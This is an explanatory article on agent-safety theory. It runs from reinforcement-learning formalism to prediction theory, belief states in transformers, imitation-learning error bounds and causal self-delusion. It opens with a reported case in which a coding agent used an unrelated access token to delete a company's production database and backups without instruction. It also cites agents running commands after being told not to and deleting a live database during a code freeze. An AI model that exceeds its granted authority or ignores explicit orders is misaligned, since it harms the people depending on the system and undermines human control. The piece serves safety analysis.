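# Safety of AI systems that act on their environment and the theory needed to analyse them

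## Systems that predict and systems that act

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it has observed. Research on agent safety studies how to get useful work from agents without unwanted damage. Much of its mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. The theory of prediction is older and simpler, but an agent, unlike a system that forecasts the weather, changes the world it learns from. A theory of agents therefore has to describe the agent's choices, the world's responses and how they affect each other.

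### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, a code editor that can run commands by itself, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

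The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for the access token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also gave authority to delete storage. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the agent's single request took nine seconds to delete the production database, which held live customer data, and the backups stored in the same volume.

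On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The missing data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

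People disagree about who was to blame. Crane blamed Cursor, but blamed Railway more. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in France, in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, that many people online blamed Crane. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab conceded that a deletion requested through the company's API took effect at once with no undo option, while the same deletion on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower access existed, though the steps for creating a token made the broadest the easiest to pick. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

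Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and most headlines focused on its reply, which he called a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The reply is therefore weak evidence about what led to the deletion. The record of the request itself is much better evidence, and it is enough to show three separate concerns.

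One concern is specification, meaning the reward, instruction or rule by which people tell an agent what to do. The agent quoted to Crane a rule about "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a tool that tracks versions of code). Read literally, the rule did not cover the agent's request to a hosting company, although any engineer would have applied it to a storage volume too. Crane treats the case as plain disobedience, and he has a point, since the agent also quoted a blunt order never to guess. Probably the rule was too narrow and the agent also disobeyed its instructions.

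The deletion was also a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require. Side effects are hard to measure because every useful action changes the environment in some way.

Nobody could step in, because nine seconds is too short for a person to notice, let alone object, and the interface offered no pause before the act and no way to undo it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which presents a framework for reconstructing losses that involve AI, gave the case a control score of zero because no enforceable boundary kept the agent from having the authority to take destructive actions. A written warning may not provide such a boundary. Crane cites an episode from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

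The PocketOS incident is one of many. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In one of them, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The registry treats such events as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 67 of them with coding agents. Its examples of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads are mostly researchers' demonstrations, while most of the harm in practice came from the agents' own decisions. Measuring how often agents fail requires benchmarks, because these catalogues don't count the tasks that agents complete without incident.

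### Agent, environment and history

The theory reduces this to an exchange of symbols. At each step the agent emits an action *a*, and the environment, which is whatever receives the action, returns an observation *o*. The history is the sequence so far, *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂ and so on. In the PocketOS case, the environment included the files on the machine, the stray token, Railway's servers and, indirectly, everyone waiting for a car.

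Two rules generate a history. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after each history and the action that follows it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the probability of a whole history as a product with two factors per step:

P(*h*ₘ | π, μ) = ∏ᵢ π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁) · μ(*o*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), with *i* running from 1 to *m*.

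The agent determines the first factor, and the world determines the second. In the second factor, the action is written do(*a*) because the agent sets it rather than observing it.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example in which a robot lives in a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with a star in cell 3. The robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. Those three cells look identical, so the robot observes only "star" or "blank". It can try to move east or west. A move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. If the robot runs into a wall, it stays where it is.

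For the history *east, blank, east, blank*, the environment's factors are 2/3 for the first blank and 0.55 for the second, which multiply to about 0.37. If the policy is always to go east, both of its factors are 1, and the history has probability of about 0.37. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin before each move, the policy's factors are both ½, the environment's factors are unchanged, and the history has probability of about 0.09.

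### Belief states

The figures 2/3 and 0.55 come from the belief state: the probabilities that an observer assigns to the hidden states of a process after a given history. Here the hidden state is the robot's cell, and the belief state starts at (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓). An action and an observation turn an old belief state *b* into a new one *b*′ by the rule

*b*′(*s*′) = P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ P(*o* | *a*, *b*).

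The update carries each cell's probability through the possible moves, removes the cells that do not fit the observation, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

After one attempt to move east, cell 2 has probability 0.30, which came from cell 1, and cell 4 has 0.30, from the case where the robot was already against the east wall. Cell 1 has 0.07 from failed moves, and the star's cell has the remaining third. Observing a blank rules out the star's cell. The other cells total 2/3, which is the environment's first factor, and dividing by it gives (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second attempt to move east and a second blank, the remaining probability is 0.55, and rescaling gives (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The robot probably started at the east end and has been bumping into the wall.

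Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the robot's current location, so an agent that has one can discard the rest of the record. But correctness is a strong condition. The calculation used the true probabilities of the corridor, and an agent that did the same arithmetic with a wrong model would get a wrong belief state.

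### Reward, value and regret

Nothing so far makes one cell better for the robot than another. A reward is a number that scores a step. Suppose the robot gets 1 on the step when it first reaches the star and 0 on every other step, and that the run lasts at most two moves. The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards when the robot follows it. Always going east misses the star with probability 0.37, so its value is 0.63. Always going west has a value of 0.37, which matches the miss probability above only by coincidence.

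The first move finds the star one time in three in either direction, so the gap comes from where the robot is likely to be when that move doesn't find the star. After an unsuccessful first move west, the belief state is (0.90, 0.05, 0, 0.05). The robot is far surer of its position than it would be after an unsuccessful move east, but it is worse off, because its most likely position is two cells from the star. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, on the grounds that in general every action does both. As the corridor shows, an action can improve the robot's information while leaving it in a worse position.

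A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with a stated better policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines regret against the best possible policy for the true environment, with rewards summed over a fixed number of steps. In the two-move corridor, the best policy has a value of 0.63 and always going west has a value of 0.36, so always going west has a regret of 0.27. Regret is a demanding standard because the comparison policy is chosen using knowledge of the environment that the learner usually lacks.

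The sum of rewards may grow without limit over an endless run. Theorists usually deal with this by discounting, which multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discounted sum as the expected undiscounted sum for a run that has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. When γ is 0.9, such a run lasts ten steps on average, and an agent that maximises the discounted sum gives little weight to rewards that come much later.

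### What a policy does to the data

For a pure predictor, the first factor in the product disappears. When someone forecasts the next symbol of a sequence, the forecast does not affect the probabilities with which the source produces symbols. Leike describes learning in this sense as a passive process that observes data without interfering with how they arise, and reserves the word "acting" for selecting actions in pursuit of a goal.

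At least in this setting, an agent's choices do not bias the inferences it draws from a given history. When the agent compares two candidate environments against the same history, the factors contributed by its policy are the same for both and cancel, as the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show. The policy does affect which histories occur, so a robot that always goes west, for example, will learn a lot about the west wall.

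Leike gives the example of DQN, a system that DeepMind built in the 2010s to learn Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DQN reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games, but it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player of that game has to get past several obstacles to a key before scoring any points, and DQN explored by making random moves, which almost never got that far. Its policy therefore produced no history with a reward to learn from. A passive learner with a recording of a competent player would have seen the player reach the key within a minute or so.

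All these definitions assume a clean boundary between an agent and its environment, with actions going out and observations coming in. Leike calls this the dualistic model and acknowledges that it suits a chess program better than a real-world agent, which is part of its environment and runs on hardware that its actions may affect.

### From predicting text to running commands

A language model starts out as a predictor. Its developers train it on a huge body of text to give a probability for each possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. The training text is fixed, so the model's outputs during this training don't change what text comes next.

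However, the trained model already has the form of a policy, because it maps a history to probabilities over what comes next. Developers then put it through reward training, in which the model's own behaviour generates its training data. The model writes many answers or attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them (by people's preferences, say, or by whether a program passes its tests), and the training makes highly rated outputs more probable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main current method for building language-model agents and notes that the predictive model typically serves only as a starting point for the policy.

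Tools are the next ingredient. An ordinary program checks the model's output for commands in an agreed format, such as commands for the computer's operating system, and runs them. The last ingredient is a loop. The program appends each result to the text and calls the model again, until the model signals that the job is finished or somebody stops it. The text so far is now a history as defined above. Each command is an action, such as the short web request containing a token at PocketOS, and each result is an observation.

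The deletion required a model to write the request, a surrounding program to send it, and a server to accept the access token and carry it out. Abdelwahab attributed the deletion to a "next word predictor machine" doing what such machines do, which leaves out the program and the server. A next-word predictor with no tools could have written the same request, but it would have stayed on the screen as text.

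Remedies also differ in which factor they change. Better training and stricter instructions change π. Railway changed μ by making deletion requests to its interface take 48 hours to become final, whether a person or a program sends them. Crane wanted more changes to μ, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, because written instructions to a model are only advisory, while the systems around it can enforce limits.

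## What sequence prediction guarantees and where the guarantee stops

A language model's behaviour as an agent depends partly on how well it predicts. Two theories describe the best a predictor can do. Solomonoff induction covers a predictor that is given no information about the source of its data. Computational mechanics covers one that is given the source's rules but must infer its current hidden state. Both theories give strong results as long as the predictor only observes the source and does not act on it.

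### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, designed a predictor that spreads its bets over every source a computer could simulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out the construction. It begins with a universal computer, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of a source ν is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The universal prior gives each source the starting weight

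*w*(ν) = 2^−K(ν).

Every computable source gets some weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The predictor, M, takes the weighted average of all the sources' forecasts. After each symbol it raises the weights of sources that gave the symbol a high probability and lowers the others. Equivalently, up to a constant factor, M gives a sequence the probability that the computer would print it if random coin tosses supplied the program.

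Suppose there are only two possible programs. One has 3 bits and prints 1 forever, and the other has 5 bits and prints 111 and then 0 forever. The shorter program starts with four times the weight of the longer, or 0.8 against 0.2 after rescaling. Both fit the first three symbols, so the predictor assigns probability 0.8 to a fourth 1. If the fourth symbol is 0, the predictor gave it probability 0.2 when the true probability was 1, an error of 0.8. It then rules out the shorter program and makes no further errors.

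Solomonoff proved in 1978 that something similar holds for every computable source. Write μ for the true source, *h* for the sequence so far and *x* for a possible next symbol. Then

Σₜ E[ Σₓ (M(*x* | *h*) − μ(*x* | *h*))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1).

The left side is the squared gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over the histories that μ produces and summed over an infinite sequence. The O(1) term is a constant that does not depend on the source. A sum of infinitely many positive terms can stay finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so M's forecasts converge on the true probabilities. When the source is deterministic, the same bound applies to the unsquared error. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the total error is at most 693, so M can give the correct next symbol a probability below one half on at most 1,386 steps, however long the sequence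 runs.

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this bound the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Low complexity matters because the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source can follow a simple pattern for a million steps and then switch to a complicated one. Its complexity includes the switch, so the bound allows a burst of errors afterwards.

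The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute M exactly. Researchers treat M as an ideal and approximate it, for instance with data compressors. The choice of universal computer matters too, since a contrived machine can make any one string look simple. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* therefore assumes a "natural" machine, but acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous definition of one.

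### Epsilon-machines and belief updating

Computational mechanics developed in physics from chaos theory and information theory. Its central question is how much of the past a predictor has to remember. If two pasts lead to the same probabilities for the entire future, a predictor can treat them as one without predicting any worse. Grouping all pasts in this way gives the states of the epsilon-machine, the smallest machine that predicts a process as well as possible.

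Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a process called Zero-One-Random as an example. It prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has the belief state (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), in the order "about to print 0", "about to print 1" and "about to print a random bit". When the observer sees a symbol *x*, the belief state η changes by the rule

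η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the process prints *x* and moves from each state to each other state. This is the corridor robot's update, rescaling included, with the actions taken out.

If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the first symbol gives (⅓, ⅔, 0) and the second gives (0, 0, 1), so the observer knows that a random bit comes next. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the result is (½, ½, 0). In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 when the history was 01, and 1 when the history was 10. A predictor that merged the two histories because they give the same probabilities for the next symbol would make errors one step later.

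Once the observer knows the current position in the cycle, three states are enough for prediction, and they make up the epsilon-machine of this process. Other processes are much harder to predict than to generate. An ideal observer of a machine with three hidden states can need to distinguish infinitely many belief states, because the observer may never learn for certain which state the machine is in.

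### Belief geometry inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learns these belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it.

The main experiment used Mess3, a process that has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. A belief about the three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point by its own rule. Applying the three rules over and over produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Mess3 is a good test because a network seems unlikely to contain this particular fractal by accident.

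After training, the team recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to find a projection onto a plane that matched the true belief states. The projection showed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

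A further experiment tested whether the network stores more than it needs to predict the next symbol. The process outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between points inside the network closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the team combined all the layers.

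*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-symbol training does not force a transformer's final output at each position to be a belief state, because the network can always look back at earlier symbols. The paper adds a training objective that encourages the output to be one. The argument concerns the final layer, where Shai and colleagues did not find the full pattern in the three-bit process either, so the two results are compatible. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues) reports that intermediate layers form fractals related to the ideal belief states but distinct from them.

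The processes in the 2024 experiments had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Natural text would need far more belief dimensions than any residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one way a network could use fewer dimensions. They ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single symbols from a vocabulary of 433, so that nothing in the data revealed the separate processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

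The trained networks needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in their activity, while a full joint representation would need 135. Networks with 480 numbers per position also kept the parts separate, even though they had more than enough room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation.

The team then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five parts depend on one another, so tracking each part separately loses information. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and where the noise was heavy they used more dimensions only later. This makes it more plausible that large models track hidden states in a compressed form, though the evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. Finding belief states in a network also does not establish how the network uses them. The 2024 experiments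 did not test whether the network performs the update rule itself.

### Histories that the source does not produce

Both theories assume that the source does not react to the predictor. That assumption can fail even for a system that only publishes forecasts, if people act on them.

Both theories also measure accuracy on the histories that the source produces. Solomonoff's bound weights each history by its probability under μ, so a predictor can be badly wrong about histories that μ almost never produces while adding almost nothing to its expected error. For example, Zero-One-Random never prints 000. After 00, the belief state puts all its probability on "about to print 1", so updating on a third 0 would require dividing by zero. A transformer given 000 would still output probabilities, but neither theory constrains them.

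This hardly matters for a pure predictor, since the source will never print 000. But an agent can create a history unlike any in the training data with one odd action, and it then has to choose its next action based on that history. The idealised agent AIXI adds optimal decision-making to Solomonoff's predictor, which raises exploration problems that a predictor doesn't face.

In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Daniel Filan said that computational mechanics seemed to be mostly about inferring a process that somebody else generates, while AI systems act in the world and change it. He asked Shai and Riechers, who had recently founded Simplex, an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, whether the theory had a developed way of describing the whole loop of inference and action.

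Riechers replied that there was "some basically preliminary work" on agents and mentioned epsilon-transducers, the counterpart of epsilon-machines for devices with inputs as well as outputs. He thought the area needed much more development. Shai had said earlier in the interview that they had not yet applied this part of the theory to neural networks. So in 2024, the researchers who found belief states in transformers did not regard that finding as a theory of agents.

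### How small errors compound

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, has quantified the gap. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system only to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the learned policy influences its own later inputs, and proved a bound on its regret that grows with the square of the task's length.

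Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *e* be the learner's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + *e*T².

With an error rate of *e* = 0.001 per step over T = 100 steps, the extra loss can reach 0.001 × 100² = 10 steps' worth. If the 100 steps were separate prediction problems, the expected number of errors would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The loss can therefore be 100 times larger for an equally accurate learner.

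A learner drives for 100 steps along a road that it cannot rejoin after leaving. If it has a one in ten chance of making the wrong choice on the first step and never errs again while on the road, its average error rate is 0.001 per step. But in a tenth of its runs it leaves the road at once and spends all 100 steps off it, so the expected number of steps off the road is 10. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the steps, the expected number is about 4.9, because roughly 90% of runs have no errors and the others spend about half their steps off the road on average.

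The bound grows with the square of the task length. It allows an extra loss of 40 at 200 steps and 1,000 at 1,000 steps, which is the most a run of that length can lose. Beyond that length the bound no longer restricts anything, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the loss as the smaller of T and *e*T².

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of language-model agents on long tasks, treats a constant, independent chance of error at each step as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. The evidence it collects suggests that runs either go fine or fail catastrophically, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen. The road example also splits into perfect and ruined runs, but this is only weak evidence that language-model agents fail by the same mechanism.

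*The Horizon Gap* also describes a failure that involves forgetting. Agents on long tasks often compress their histories to save space. If the compression keeps only what is relevant to the task, it can drop a safety constraint set at the start that has not come up since. The compressed history might still be good enough to predict the next step of the task.

### Why correction during interaction helps

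A good driver rarely leaves the road, so their demonstrations contain few examples of getting back onto it. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to supply the missing examples. The learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far and drives again, repeating the process. In tests on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

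The bound improves because training now covers the situations that the learner's own policy produces, so *e* measures errors in those situations. The extra cost is then at most *ue*T, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3 or less, the bound for 100 steps is 3 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.3. Comparing this with 10 may slightly overstate the improvement, because *e* may be higher in the unfamiliar situations that the learner reaches.

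When even the expert cannot recover, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. Correction therefore helps with mistakes that somebody can undo. If Railway had been unable to restore the data, correction after the deletion would have done little for PocketOS.

Current work still relies on the same idea. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard remedy for compounding errors. In *RaC* (2025), people steer a robot back to a familiar situation before showing it how to finish the task. Steering back makes no progress on the task, but it teaches the robot to try again. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) applies correction to language-model agents. A small model attempts a task, a larger one corrects its first error, and the small model continues from there. If the small model then completes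 the task, the corrected run becomes training data.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) disputes how much of the problem comes from cloning itself. It studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, the kind used to train language models, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses one policy at every step, the paper proves that the learner's regret, meaning its shortfall relative to the expert, grows in proportion to T instead of T² for a given number of demonstrations. The proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of multiplying a per-step error rate by the number of steps. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the length of the task, longer tasks did not increase regret.

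Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the available policies, querying the expert during training cannot improve on this kind of cloning. Their results show that dependence on the square of T is not inevitable when learning from recordings, although Ross and Bagnell's bound is still the best possible for a given error rate. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning is probably unstable in practice and that interaction probably helps, and they think existing theory is too coarse to explain why. Their main results assume that one of the policies the learner can choose from matches the expert exactly, an assumption that can fail when the expert acted on information the learner cannot see.

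## Actions as interventions, not evidence

A learner can predict an expert perfectly and still draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. When the expert acts on information that the learner cannot see, the expert's actions reveal some of that information, but the learner's copies of those actions reveal none of it. A theory of agents therefore has to distinguish observing an action from setting it.

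### Observing and intervening

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a farmer's sprinkler. The season *t* affects how long the sprinkler runs, *d*, and how much rain falls, *r*. The sprinkler and the rain together determine how slippery the pavement is, *s*. The probability of any combination is

P(*t*, *d*, *r*, *s*) = P(*t*) · P(*d* | *t*) · P(*r* | *t*) · P(*s* | *d*, *r*).

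Observing *d* means looking only at the days when the sprinkler happened to run for that long. An intervention, written do(*d*), sets the running time from outside, whatever the season. Because the season no longer influences the sprinkler, the formula for the intervention drops the factor P(*d* | *t*) and keeps all the others.

Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season, when the sprinkler runs on 90% of days and rain falls on 10%. In the wet season the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and rain falls on 60%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry with probability 0.9, so the chance of rain is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, so the chance of rain stays at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

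Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-notation, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018):

- Association: how likely is rain, given that the sprinkler is running?
- Intervention: how likely is rain if the farmer turns the sprinkler on?
- Counterfactual: the sprinkler ran and a visitor slipped. Would the visitor have slipped if the farmer had left it off?

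According to Pearl, answering a question at one level of the causal hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. Records of when the sprinkler ran and when it rained are therefore not enough to determine what turning the sprinkler on would do.

### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) applies the distinction to models that predict sequences. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The box with the prize, θ, is equally likely to be either one, so P(θ) = ½. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out θ.

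Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = (½ · 1) ÷ (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1.

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the expert knew where the prize was.

Now the model chooses. It predicts that the expert would choose each box with probability ½, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, the same calculation gives P(prize | *a*) = 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have been equally certain that the prize was there. The true chance is ½, because the choice was random and didn't depend on where the prize was.

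Treating the choice as an intervention corrects the error. The expert's rule P(*a* | θ) gives way to the coin toss, which has probability ½ wherever the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) = (½ · ½) ÷ (½ · ½ + ½ · ½) = ½.

The chance of a prize is then P(prize | do(*a*)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

The mistake also occurs when the expert is fallible. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, the first calculation becomes (½ · 0.9) ÷ (½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1) = 0.9, so P(prize | *a*) = 0.9. Treating the action as an intervention still gives 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken inference a self-delusion and θ a confounder, meaning a hidden common cause of the action and its outcome.

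The right answer depends on the causal order. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the player chose, choosing box 1 really would make a prize certain. The records of that game would look the same, with a prize in every opened box, so a model could not learn from any amount of such data which game it is in.

### The factor that the intervention removes

After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the two ways of updating are

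P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*a* | θ) · P(*o* | θ, *a*)

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*o* | θ, *a*),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". The intervention removes P(*a* | θ), the evidence that an informed expert's choice would have carried. An agent can learn from the effects of its action, but not from having taken it.

When an agent compares the likelihoods of two environments, the factors from its own policy cancel because they are the same in both. But the expert's policy depends on θ, so its factors remain in the comparison unless the agent removes them.

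Opening a box reveals its contents with certainty, but feedback is often noisier. Ortega and colleagues also tested a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. The correct update lowers the probability that arm 3 is best from 0.20 to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08. If the agent treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability instead rises to (0.6 × 0.25) ÷ (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33. Each losing pull of arm 3 then doubles the odds in its favour over any other arm, because the pull multiplies them by six and the missing reward divides them by only three.

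Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With the wrong update, the agent found the best arm in one run and settled mostly on worse arms in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and collected five rewards in all. With the correct update, the agent tried several arms in all three runs and then favoured the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic of the two updates explains the difference.

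### Thompson sampling

The corrected agent chooses its next action from P(*a*ₜ₊₁ | do(*a*₁…*a*ₜ), *o*₁…*o*ₜ), which averages the expert's choices over the tasks θ that remain possible. The agent can draw from the same distribution more easily by picking one θ at random according to its current probability, then acting as the expert would if that θ were true. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for balancing exploration against the use of existing knowledge.

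In the slot-machine game after the losing pull, the agent picks arm 3 as its working guess with probability 0.08 and each other arm with probability 0.23. It then pulls an arm as an expert with that belief would. Its guesses vary while the evidence is unclear, so it keeps testing the alternatives. Ortega and colleagues note that the resulting policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions. The agent using the wrong update also draws from a distribution over tasks, but its own past choices have distorted that distribution.

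### Conditioning on success

A popular way to turn a predictor into an agent is to train it on records of both good and bad outcomes, then have it predict which action usually precedes a good outcome. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing a goal is itself an action, so the model must not treat the goal as evidence about the world.

Suppose roads are clear on half of all mornings, and a driver arrives on time on 90% of clear mornings and 30% of the others. Conditioning on an on-time arrival raises the probability of clear roads from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. But wanting to be on time has no effect on the roads, so it leaves that probability at 0.5. If drivers who know that the roads are clear leave later, an agent that copies on-time drivers will leave too late.

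Conditioning can also mislead an agent about its own skill. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart. A model that conditions on winning therefore starts with a diamond only one time in three.

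Starting with a diamond is the better move for this model, because it would then choose two more. Its prediction, however, reflects random players, who usually do not choose two more diamonds after the first. The model's chance of winning is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × ½ = 2/3, but it would be 1 if the model always started with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games leads to an optimal policy. In this game, retraining raises the chance of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

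### When the problem disappears

If the learner can see θ, the expert's choice adds no information about it, so conditioning and intervening give the same forecast. The same is true when the expert uses only what the learner can see. Observations can also be informative enough to reveal the task. If each box had a window, for example, the learner would see the prize and have nothing to infer from its own choice. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

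Where hidden information remains, training can teach the learner to update correctly. In one method, the learner acts and the expert then names the action the expert would have taken. The method scores the learner on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but records the learner's own action in the history. This procedure resembles DAgger. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from hidden information remains however accurate the learner is and however much data it has.

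Learning from recordings alone is harder. If the learner opens a different box than the recorded expert did, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the learner's choice may come from a different task. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem.

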